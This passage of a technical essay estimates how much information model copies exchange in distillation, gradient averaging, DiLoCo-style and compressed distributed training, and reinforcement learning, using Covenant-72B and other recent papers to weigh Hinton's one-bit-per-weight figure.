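Here *g* is the hidden vector, U is a fixed table of V × *d* weights and *b* is an optional list of V constants. Usually *d* is a few thousand, while V is often above 100,000. Only *g* changes from one position to the next, so at most *d* numbers can vary freely. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) made this limit well known as a weakness of language models, because a model with a short hidden vector can't represent every possible pattern of probabilities.

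A tiny model with *d* = 1 shows why. Its vocabulary is "tea", "coffee", "water" and "juice", with logits of 2*g*, *g*, 0 and −*g*. If "tea" is 2.7 times as likely as "coffee", a student that has these formulas can calculate that *g* = 1 and that the four probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The log-probabilities of "tea" and "coffee" are enough because *d* + 1 = 2.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on seven open-weight models with hidden vectors of 2,048 to 8,192 numbers. In all seven, *d* + 1 log-probabilities were enough to reconstruct the whole distribution almost perfectly. For Qwen3-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 152,000 and a *d* of 4,096, the possible payloads per position are:

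| What the teacher sends | Bits per position | What the student can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | about 17 | a single random draw |
| 50 draws, about 12 different tokens | about 290 | a noisy but unbiased estimate |
| Top 256 tokens | 12,288 | the most likely tokens |
| Hidden vector | 65,536 | every probability |
| All logits | 2.4 million | every probability |

The hidden vector is 37 times smaller than the list of logits and contains the same information, provided the student's side also has U, a table of about 620 million numbers that has to be sent only once. Developers already use this shortcut. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model of 1.6 trillion weights that the Chinese lab DeepSeek made by training specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, DeepSeek stored the teachers' hidden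 vectors and rebuilt the logits during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach. Someone distilling a closed model through a public interface can't use this shortcut, because they get neither the hidden vectors nor U.

A student can train well on 12 sampled tokens per position, even though it takes 4,097 log-probabilities to recover the teacher's exact state, and so its full distribution, at one position. The student doesn't need to recover that state, because it learns from billions of positions and the random errors in its targets tend to cancel out. Top-*k* errors don't cancel, because they go in the same direction every time.

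The hidden vectors for different texts also overlap. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) collected logits for many combinations of prompts and responses and found that relatively few patterns account for most of the variation. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. A student that has already seen many soft targets may therefore predict much of the next one. If so, even 65,536 bits is well above the amount of new information in that target.

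The student also has a bottleneck. Its output layer has the same form as the teacher's, so the gradient for its V logits has to pass through a hidden vector to reach the rest of the network. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured this gradient in several families of language models during ordinary training on text, and found that 95–99% of its size is lost at this step. They argue that this slows learning considerably. They also prove that a hidden vector of two numbers is enough, in principle, for a model to give the most likely token the right probability, so the limit affects the fine detail of the distribution more than the top prediction. For a student with a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, hard and soft targets both reach the layers below the output as a gradient of 4,096 numbers per position, but the soft target's gradient has no sampling noise.

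## What copies send when they average

Copies that average their gradients send one number for every weight in the model, which is why the figures for averaging are so large. The size of a teacher's message in distillation depends instead on the size of the vocabulary or the length of the hidden vector.

### One round of gradient averaging

Gradient averaging is the standard way to train a large model on many chips, and engineers usually call it data-parallel training. A round with R copies works like this:

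1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy takes its own batch of examples and computes a gradient from it.
3. The copies add up their gradients entry by entry and divide by R.
4. Each copy feeds the average to its optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights. The optimizers are identical, so the changes are too, and the copies still match when the next round starts.

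Suppose a model has a single weight, *w* = 1, and predicts *w* times its input. One copy gets the input 1 with the right answer 3. It predicts 1, and if the error is half the squared difference, the gradient is (1 − 3) × 1 = −2. A second copy gets the input 2 with the right answer 2, which it predicts correctly, so its gradient is 0. The average gradient is −1. If the optimizer subtracts half this average, both copies move to *w* = 1.5, although the second copy never saw the example that caused the change.

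When the batches are of equal size, the average is exactly the gradient that one machine would have computed from all the examples together, so gradient averaging is no better or worse than training on a single very fast machine. In the CEOInterviews excerpt, Hinton called this "very democratic", because every copy changes by the average of the changes that all the copies computed. The drawback is that rare discoveries have little effect. If one copy in a thousand finds a fact that is missing from the other batches, its gradient makes up only a thousandth of the average.

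The copies only need the sum of their gradients, so they don't have to send every gradient to every other copy. *Learned Gradient Compression for Distributed Deep Learning* (Abrahamyan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two common arrangements. In one, each copy sends its gradient to a central server and gets the average back. In the other, R copies form a ring and each divides its gradient into R parts. The parts travel around the ring for R − 1 transfers while each copy adds its own numbers, and the finished sums then travel around for another R − 1. Each copy sends 2(R − 1)/R times the size of its gradient, which is less than two gradients for any number of copies.

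### Where the billions and the trillion come from

The payload of one gradient is:

payload = number of weights × bits per number

Computers usually store each gradient entry in 16 or 32 bits, so a model with a billion weights has a payload of 16 or 32 billion bits. The payload reaches a trillion bits at 62.5 billion weights with 16-bit entries, or at about 31 billion weights with 32-bit entries. Without compression, Hinton's model with a trillion weights would send 16 or 32 trillion bits instead of one trillion.

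Since the payload doesn't grow with the batch, any comparison per token depends on how much text each copy processes between exchanges.

### Averaging after many local steps

Few connections are fast enough to carry trillions of bits after every batch, so gradient averaging normally needs thousands of chips close together. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, reduces this burden by letting the copies train separately for a while. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, set out the procedure:

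1. All the copies start from the shared weights θ.
2. Each copy trains on its own part of the data for H steps without communicating. Copy *r* ends up with weights θᵣ.
3. Each copy computes its weight change, θᵣ − θ, and the copies average these changes.
4. An outer optimizer applies the average to θ, and the result becomes the new shared weights.

In the simplest version, with a step size of η, the new weights are:

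θ_new = θ + η · (1/R) Σ (θᵣ − θ)

If η is 1, the θ terms cancel and the new weights are the average of the copies' weights, so averaging weights and averaging weight changes give the same result. DiLoCo usually adds momentum, which means the outer optimizer keeps a running total of earlier changes and continues partly in their direction. Removing the momentum raised the loss of a model with 512 million weights from 2.76 to 2.87 in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026).

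The message still has one number per weight, but the copies send it once every H steps. H is often 30, and some experiments use 100 or more.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, loosens the arrangement further. Its method divides the weights into 24 parts and synchronizes one part at each step, so each part goes out once every 24 steps. A central program averages the parts that arrive in time, without waiting for slow or broken copies. The copies start from the same weights and averaging keeps bringing them closer together, but they are hardly ever identical.

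The results were still about as good as with ordinary gradient averaging. Eight copies of a 5-billion-weight model, trained on a trillion tokens, scored an average of 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for the standard method. They needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Models with up to 9 billion weights gave similar results. The team's main aim was to cope with hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, the decoupled copies spent 88% of the available time on useful work, compared with 58% for standard training.

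### How far the payload shrinks

Exchanging less often reduces the number of messages, and compression makes each one smaller. Sarfi and colleagues do both in a method called SparseLoCo. After its local steps, each copy does the following:

- It takes its new weight change and adds whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds, multiplied by 0.95.
- It picks the largest entries in each block of 4,096 weights.
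- It rounds each of these to one of four values, which takes 2 bits.
- It sends the rounded values with their positions and keeps the remainder for the next round.

Suppose a copy can send only one of two entries in each round. If its first changes are 0.5 and 0.2, it sends the 0.5 and keeps the 0.2. If the next changes are 0.3 and 0.2, the second entry becomes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.39, so the copy sends that instead of the 0.3. A weight that needs many small changes in the same direction is therefore updated eventually.

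The table compares the methods on the model with 512 million weights. Eight copies trained on 10 billion tokens in total. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both used 15 local steps per round. The total column shows message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Entries sent | Size of one message | Exchanges | Total per copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient averaging | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
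| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo sent about 3% of the entries and came within 0.01 of the loss for full gradient averaging, with almost 900 times less data sent. Each message used 0.27 bits per weight. Sending only 0.78% of the entries reduced learning somewhat. Local steps seem important to SparseLoCo's result, because DeMo, which compresses the gradient at every step instead, got the loss down only to 2.83 with 10 MB messages.

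SparseLoCo surprisingly did better than DiLoCo, even though DiLoCo sent every entry. Sarfi and colleagues think the unsent remainder acts like momentum, since both carry earlier changes into later rounds. They tested this by giving each copy its own momentum and deleting the largest entries after every exchange, as SparseLoCo does with its remainder. The loss barely changed, from 2.760 to 2.761. They also compared ways of compressing the changes in a version of DiLoCo without momentum. Rounding to 2 bits made no difference, sending random entries made the result slightly worse, and sending the largest entries improved it.

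In distillation, keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens often made students worse, because they never received the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens. SparseLoCo also leaves out the smaller entries of an update at each exchange, but it can send them later.

The payload formula counts only weights or gradients. Adam, the most common optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each weight, and some methods synchronize these too, which triples the payload. *Lordo* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) shrinks these averages by storing them along a few directions per layer. Together with less frequent exchanges, this cut communication to about a tenth of what a similar method needed when it synchronized at every step. Perplexity rose by less than 1% for models with 125 million and 720 million weights.

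In 2021, Abrahamyan and colleagues used the overlap between copies' gradients to compress them further. They trained each of two image networks across two machines and estimated that about 80% of the entropy in a layer's gradient was common to both machines. The experiment is too old and too small to be strong evidence about language models. The number of bits in an update also doesn't measure how much of it is new to the receiver.

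### Covenant-72B

The largest test of these methods over the ordinary internet came in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers used SparseLoCo to train a language model with 72.7 billion weights. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system rewarded them for useful work. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. Each round used updates from up to 20 copies, with an average of 16.9.

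A training run that anyone can join needs a way to deal with bad updates. A validator program applied a sample of the updates to the model and measured whether the loss went down. It also checked whether each sampled update helped more on the data assigned to the participant who sent it than on other data, to catch people who submitted someone else's work. The system then rescaled the updates so that no single copy could dominate the average.

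In each round, a copy trained on 11.8 million tokens (30 local steps of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long). Lidin and colleagues don't give a total for all copies. Multiplying by 16.9 copies gives 199 million tokens per round, but this assumes that every copy finished all its steps. Dividing the 1.09 trillion tokens of the main training phase by its 6,100 rounds avoids that assumption and gives 179 million, so the true average is probably close to 180 million.

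Each copy sent 64 of every 4,096 entries. An entry took 14 bits, of which 2 were for the value and 12 for the position:

- Raw payload at 32 bits per weight: 2.33 trillion bits.
- Compressed payload: 72.7 billion × (64/4,096) × 14 = 15.9 billion bits, or about 2 GB.
- Compression ratio: 146.
- Compressed bits per weight: 0.22.

Most of the message therefore consists of positions. A perfect code would need only 7.36 bits per position, but the team found that codes close to this limit were too slow to be worth using. Downloads shrink less than uploads because the copies choose different entries, so each copy downloads every other copy's message separately instead of a single sum. With 20 copies, each one downloads 19 messages, or about 300 billion bits.

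A round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The stated speed limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads can't be right, because uploading 15.9 billion bits at that limit would take 145 seconds, about twice the communication time. The limits would fit much better if they were in megabytes per second.

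The table compares the finished model with K2, a 65-billion-weight model from the LLM360 project, and LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta. Both were trained in ordinary data centers. The scores are percentages of correct answers with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
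| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches K2 and is a little behind LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. It is far ahead of two earlier models trained over the internet, which had 10 billion and 40 billion weights and scored 32.7 and 24.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The fine-tuned chat version of Covenant-72B scored 26.3 on the MATH test, above the chat versions of K2 (19.1) and LLaMA-2-70B (10.7), but it did worse than K2 on simpler arithmetic problems (63.9 against 79.0).

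These results don't isolate the effect of compression, because the models differ in their data and training recipes. For example, a short final phase on higher-quality text raised Covenant-72B's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, and without it the model would have scored below both other models on that test. The experiment with 512 million weights is better evidence that compression does little harm, since everything else stayed the same. Covenant-72B shows that the method still works with a model over 100 times larger.

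At 0.22 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights would send about 220 billion bits per exchange. Hinton's figure of one bit per weight is at least 16 times smaller than the raw payload and almost five times larger than a well-compressed one.

### Updates too small to register

Payloads can also shrink because most changes to the weights make no immediate difference. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found this in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, a typical step left about 99% of the weights that the model computes with exactly the same.

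The cause is rounding. The training program stores a precise 32-bit version of each weight, but the model computes with a 16-bit version in a format called BF16, which has only 128 possible values between 1 and 2. A change has to be larger than about 1/256 of the weight to alter the rounded value reliably. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable if the steps are too large, so a single step typically changes a weight by only about 0.000003. Such a weight needs around 13 steps in the same direction to reach the next rounded value. About 99% of the gradients' entries are nonzero, and the small changes add up in the 32-bit version until they alter the 16-bit one.

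Miahi and Belilovsky used this to build two systems. One, PULSESync, sends new weights from a training machine to copies that only generate attempts at problems, and it sends only the rounded values that have changed. With a 7-billion-weight model over the public internet, the average upload was 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and the receivers reconstructed the weights exactly.

PULSELoCo applies the same idea to averaging. Each copy takes several local steps, sends the entries that are large enough to change a rounded value, and carries the others forward. With four copies of a 7-billion-weight model and eight local steps, the copies sent about 5% of the entries. The payload, measured by encoded message size rather than network traffic, fell from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB per copy. Learning was sometimes slower at first, but final scores on math problems were within the normal variation between DiLoCo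 runs.

| System | Weights | Raw payload | Compressed payload | Compressed bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 512 million | 8.2 billion bits | 138 million bits | 0.27 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 2.33 trillion bits | 15.9 billion bits | 0.22 |
| PULSELoCo | 7.6 billion | 244 billion bits | 14 billion bits | 1.9 |
| PULSESync (no averaging) | 7.6 billion | 122 billion bits | 0.9 billion bits | 0.11 |

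The raw payloads are calculated at 32 bits per weight for Covenant-72B and PULSELoCo, and at 16 bits for the others. PULSELoCo uses more bits per weight than SparseLoCo mainly because it sends each selected value at full 32-bit precision.

### What averaging requires

The copies need the same architecture so that their lists of weights line up. Even then, two networks can average badly if they trained separately from different starting points.

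The order of a network's hidden units, the units between input and output, is arbitrary. Suppose a network has one input *x* and two hidden units, each of which passes on its signal if the signal is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs.

| | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | the size of *x*, ignoring its sign |
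| Network B | −1 | 1 | the size of *x*, ignoring its sign |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | always 0 |

Both networks compute the same function, but their average computes nothing. Swapping the two units in network B would fix this. Finding the right order is much harder in a real network, since a layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. If the networks have learned different features, there may be no right order.

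Starting every copy from the same weights largely prevents this. If unit 7 starts out the same in every copy and doesn't change too much, it will still have a similar role in every copy when they average. Horoi and colleagues cite earlier findings that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to stay in the same basin, a region of weights where the error is low. A model with the average of their weights then usually has a low error too. DiLoCo can train a model from scratch because the copies return to the same weights after every round.

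Nobody has found a fixed limit on how far copies can drift apart, but several experiments show that results get worse as they drift further. Horoi and colleagues trained a model with 178 million weights using different numbers of copies. They used 30 local steps and kept total training and total batch size the same. Standard gradient averaging had a loss of 2.881.

| Copies | DiLoCo loss | IsoLoCo loss |
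|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | 2.842 |
| 8 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 3.077 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 3.355 | 3.160 |

With 128 copies, each processed only about 4,000 tokens per step, so noisy local training may account for part of the increase. The way the copies combine their changes also matters. IsoLoCo, the paper's own method, treats the average change to each layer as a mixture of separate directions and makes them all equally strong. Most of its improvement comes from weakening a few directions that would otherwise dominate. In these tests, training longer between averages did less harm than adding copies. With eight copies, going from 30 to 240 local steps raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.950 to 3.008.

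Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, report much worse damage. They trained a model with about 550 million weights using eight copies and 100 local steps. Its pretraining loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with standard training. After fine-tuning, it scored 24.7% on MMLU, compared with 33.0% for the standard model and 25% for guessing. Switching to standard training after pretraining didn't help, and that model scored 24.5%. Acker and colleagues conclude that the copies' internal representations had drifted apart in a way that later training couldn't repair.

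Their results are a warning that a smooth loss curve can hide problems, but the explanation is uncertain because they didn't measure the representations directly. The loss gap was also larger than the 0.13 that Horoi and colleagues found with a smaller model and 240 local steps, so the particular settings may have been partly to blame. Permanent damage is possible but not inevitable, since Douillard and colleagues found that training with their method did not hinder later fine-tuning, and Covenant-72B's chat version performed well.

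The limit is tighter in reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky could use only four to eight local steps before training became unstable, because the copies keep changing while they learn from attempts generated by older weights. This is a problem for Hinton's expectation that sharing will matter most for agents acting in the real world, since they would also learn from their own attempts.

Hinton describes thousands of identical agents looking at thousands of different datasets. Horoi and colleagues trained at most 128 copies, all with the same objective, on parts of a single dataset. When models learn different tasks before merging, the merged model often does worse on each task than the model trained on it. The gap grows with more models and longer separate training. Copies trained on very different data can avoid this problem by averaging their gradients after every step, but then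 they have to communicate far more often.

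## How much of an averaged update is new information

An update's size depends on the number of weights, but a copy can't learn more from it than from the examples used to compute it. Suppose one copy of a trillion-weight model trains on the sentence about bread and sends the gradient to another copy. At 16 bits per entry, the gradient takes up 16 trillion bits. The receiver has the same weights, so it could have computed the same gradient from the sentence. It therefore can't learn more from the gradient than from the sentence, which carries at most about 340 bits.

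Copies do send trillions of bits, but the receiver could compute nearly all of them from a much shorter message and the weights it already has. This is the main objection to Hinton's figure.

### Why a gradient can't hold more than its batch

Suppose the receiver knows that the sender read one of four equally likely sentences. Each sentence has exactly one gradient, so at most four gradients are possible. Although each gradient is a trillion numbers long, it gives the receiver at most 2 bits of new information.

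The general proof is short. Let W be the shared weights, B the sender's batch and G its gradient. The training program computes G from B and W, so H(G | B, W) = 0. Entropy is never negative, so H(B | G, W) ≥ 0. Adding up the uncertainty about B and G in either order gives:

H(B, G | W) = H(B | W) + H(G | B, W) = H(B | W)

H(B, G | W) = H(G | W) + H(B | G, W) ≥ H(G | W)

Therefore:

H(G | W) ≤ H(B | W) ≤ H(B)

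This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states in a more general form. Processing data cannot increase the information it holds about its source. The gradient therefore holds no more information about bread than the text does.

An average of gradients from R copies is computed from R batches. Each copy already has its own batch, so the average can add at most the information in the other R − 1 batches.

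The proof assumes that the batch and the weights determine the update completely. In practice, a receiver that wanted to rebuild an update would need several other things:

- The sender's optimizer state, such as Adam's running averages, and any unsent remainder of earlier updates.
- The seed for any random numbers in the training program. A seed is a short number from which a program generates a long sequence that looks random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.
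- Arithmetic that gives the same result on both machines. Computers round after each operation, so the order matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1.
- The sender's training recipe. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a system in which participants may change theirs, for example by training on extra text.

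None of this justifies the figure of a trillion. The optimizer state comes from earlier batches, so an update can hold information about earlier text, but the total over the whole run can't exceed what all the batches held. A seed adds a few dozen bits. Rounding differences are harder to dismiss because they are unpredictable and strictly count as new bits, but they hold no information about the world. They would matter mainly if copies recomputed each other's updates, since small differences could build up until the copies no longer matched.

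### Text against updates in the Covenant-72B run

Covenant-72B shows how large the gap is in practice. Each copy trained on 11.8 million tokens per round. Lidin and colleagues report a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, so identifying a token takes 18 bits. The table compares what a copy could send after one round.

| Message | Bits | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Update at 32 bits per weight | 2.33 trillion | 32 |
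| Compressed update, as sent | 15.9 billion | 0.22 |
| Text at 18 bits per token | 212 million | 0.003 |
| Text at 3 bits per token | 35 million | 0.0005 |

Sending the text would take about 11,000 times fewer bits than sending the uncompressed update and 75 times fewer than sending the compressed one.

The estimate of 3 bits per token is the more realistic measure of surprise, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses the same figure for the training signal in text. Identical copies can send text at close to this rate by using their own model as a compressor. The sender and receiver both compute the model's probability *p* for each possible next token, so the sender needs only about log₂(1/*p*) bits to identify the right one. In prequential coding, both then train on the text they have just sent or decoded, so they remain identical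 without exchanging weights.

An average over 20 copies contains more new information because it draws on 19 batches the receiver hasn't trained on. Those batches hold at most 4 billion bits, or 0.06 bits per weight. For an exchange to provide a trillion new bits, the other copies would have to process at least 56 billion tokens between exchanges. That is about 300 times the total for all Covenant-72B copies in a typical round.

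The result would be different for richer data. If a copy processed two million uncompressed images between exchanges, at about 1.2 million bits each, its batch would contain more bits than Covenant-72B's raw update. Hinton's agents in the real world might collect that much video in a day. Most of it would be predictable from the previous frame, but the text calculation still doesn't directly apply to these agents.

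For text, even the 212 million bits may overstate the new information in an update. Gauntlet, the system that assigned work to Covenant-72B's participants, picks each participant's text from a public dataset. In the version Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the choice depends only on a seed, the participant and the round. Anyone with the dataset and the seed can work out which text another participant was assigned, so that participant's update holds no new information for them if the participant followed the instructions.

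The same 2025 paper includes a case that exactly fits Hinton's estimate of one bit per weight. Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion weights and reduced each entry of the combined update to a plus or minus sign. The standard script had each of the 15 contributors read about 400,000 tokens per round. At 18 bits per token, the contributors together read about 108 million bits of text to produce an update of 1.2 billion bits.

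Copies also learn less from each other when their examples are alike. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, score how much an example's gradient *g* stands out from the rest:

score = *g*ᵀS⁻¹*g*

S is a table that summarizes the directions and sizes of the other gradients, with a small constant λ added so that the calculation always works. Suppose a model has two weights, and ten examples have the gradient (1, 0) while one has (0, 1). With λ = 0.1, each of the ten scores 0.11 and the odd one scores 10. Abdelghafar and colleagues prove that the sum of these scores over training limits how much the finished model can reveal about whether a given example was in its training data. Their example of common knowledge is the date of the Battle of Waterloo, which a model trained on a large body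 of text could state whether or not it had read one particular sentence about the battle. By the same reasoning, a copy's gradient from that sentence gives little new information to copies that have read similar sentences, however many weights the gradient affects.

### Changing every weight with a seed and a number

Some training methods avoid sending weights or gradients altogether. They don't send the text either, which is useful in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model on data they want to keep private. One step works like this:

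1. A copy uses a seed to generate a random direction *z*, with one number per weight.
2. It moves its weights slightly along *z*, then slightly the other way, and measures the error each time.
3. It divides the difference between the errors by the distance between the two points. The result is a single number *ρ*, the slope of the error along *z*.
4. It changes the weights by −*ηρz*, where *η* is the step size.

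Another copy can generate *z* from the same seed, so it needs only the seed and *ρ* to make the same change, even if the model has a trillion weights. For example, if *z* = (0.5, −1), *ρ* = 2 and *η* = 0.1, the change is (−0.1, 0.2).

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models*, used this to fine-tune all the weights of language models with less than 18 kilobytes of communication per round. A single 16-bit gradient for a model with 3 billion weights is over 300,000 times larger. Across six test scenarios, their best version scored on average 7% higher than the best practical alternative on a measure of overlap with reference answers.

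Each copy has to replay every participant's steps, which is slow. With 50 participants per round, each taking 200 steps, a copy has 300,000 steps to replay after 30 rounds. Qin and colleagues estimated that this would take more than 60 hours on an Apple M2 chip and more than five hours on an Nvidia V100. Their solution was to reuse a fixed pool of K seeds. The program adds up the slopes for each seed, so a copy only has to apply K changes to the original weights, however long training lasts.

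Evolution strategies use a similar trick. They test many randomly altered versions of a model and move the weights toward the versions that score best. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights, testing only 30 versions per step. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. An 8-billion-weight Llama model went from 8.1% correct to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best reinforcement learning run. The method generated the random changes from seeds mainly to save memory, but copies of the model that shared the seeds would need to exchange only 30 scores per step, or 960 bits at 32 bits each.

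*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) presents EGGROLL, a training method designed around this kind of exchange. Each worker tests its own altered version of the model and shares one score, and every worker then rebuilds all the alterations from known seeds. A small language model trained from scratch with EGGROLL, using up to 1,048,576 versions per step, reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer (the usual design for language models) trained by backpropagation with a basic optimizer reached 3.58. Neither loss is good by current standards, since 3 bits per token is less than 1 bit per byte.

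The large population reflects how little each short message reveals about the gradient. A slope covers only one direction, while the gradient of an *m* × *n* table of weights has *mn* independent entries. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) finds that the noise in a full random estimate grows in proportion to *mn* + 1, which is about 17 million for a 4,096 by 4,096 table. EGGROLL's simplest directions, which take *m* + *n* random numbers to build, add only 0.1% to that noise. They require less computation, but the estimate is still very noisy.

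These methods change every weight without sending a separate message for each one. Their changes differ from those an ordinary gradient would make and are usually less accurate, so the methods don't show that an ordinary gradient would fit into 18 kilobytes. The results on large language models also come from fine-tuning, where the model has already learned most of what the task requires.

### The signal in a reinforcement learning run

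In reinforcement learning, outside information comes from the reward for each attempt, which is often just a verdict of right or wrong, so the amount is small enough to count. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates the total for one run in which the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 math problems. If each verdict is worth one bit, the run provided about 320,000 bits.

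The model had 8 billion weights, so a single 16-bit gradient would have a payload of 128 billion bits, or 400,000 times the signal in the entire run. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, gives 5.3 million bits of signal from 5.3 million attempts. Both signal figures are upper estimates, because a verdict carries a full bit only if the model has an even chance of being right.

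The attempts are much longer than the verdicts, but another copy could regenerate them from the weights, the problems and a seed. Copies that share all three would need to exchange only rewards to stay identical. If they also had the answers, they could work out the rewards themselves and wouldn't need to exchange anything.

Thinking Machines tested whether learning from so little signal requires many trainable parameters. It used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two narrow matrices. The smallest version has 3 million trainable parameters for this model, and it did as well as training all 8 billion.

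*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the update much further. Its method generates fixed random tables and learns only how strongly to apply each one. With 13 learned numbers of 16 bits each, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A copy that already has the original weights and the random tables needs only those 208 bits, or 26 bytes, to gain the whole improvement. With 120 learned numbers, the model reached 95%.

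Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues think this is because a model trained by imitation must also learn wording and other details that don't matter, while the reward separates useful features from the rest. They found that imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

The 26-byte update probably brings out abilities already in the model's weights rather than teaching it mathematics. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training, and Llama models needed more numbers than Qwen to reach the same performance. This makes reinforcement learning a particularly favorable case for short messages, while the initial training on text needs far longer ones.

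### How much a whole training run adds up to

Even compressed text contains more than a copy needs, because much of its surprise lies in wording. A different sentence about bread would often teach a model just as much. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use this to reduce the message further. Sender and receiver hold identical students, and only the sender has a teacher:

1. Both students generate the same numbered list of possible training batches from a shared seed.
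2. The sender picks one, using a rule that makes its choices as likely as if the teacher had written them.
3. The sender transmits the number of that batch.
4. Both students train on it, so they stay identical.

The average cost is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the teacher's probabilities *q* differ from the student's *p*:

KL = Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*p*)

If the student gives "tea" and "coffee" equal probability and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, each word takes 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the student and teacher already agree, each word takes almost zero bits, however unpredictable the text is.

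In tests on models with 100 million weights, encoding the training run took 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than sending the actual text. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, the whole run took about one bit per weight, or 0.05 bits per token. The number of bits per weight fell as models grew.

Hinton applies the figure of one bit per weight to each exchange, but here it covers everything the model learned in training. If the finished model takes only about a trillion bits to describe, a run with thousands of exchanges can't provide a trillion new bits each time. The result is an upper limit for a student that closely approximates its teacher, so it leaves out some details of the teacher's weights, which seem to matter little for performance.

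The method can't send a large model quickly, because the sender has to search through about 2ᴷᴸ candidates. For a batch that takes 100 bits to send, that is about 10³⁰ candidates. Splitting the batch into smaller blocks speeds up the search but makes the message longer. Qiu and colleagues use the method mainly for measurement, since they can calculate the message's length without finding the message.

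### Finished work

The best reply to the data-processing argument is that it ignores the time and computation needed to extract information. In Shannon's theory, a receiver already has any information it could compute from its data, however long that would take. Copies of a model share mainly to avoid that computation.

If 20 copies in the Covenant-72B run had exchanged text instead of updates, each would have had to repeat the other 19's training. A round would have taken 400 minutes instead of about 20, so the group would have learned no faster than one copy alone. Gauntlet's payments reflect this, since participants received text that anyone could download and were paid for useful updates.

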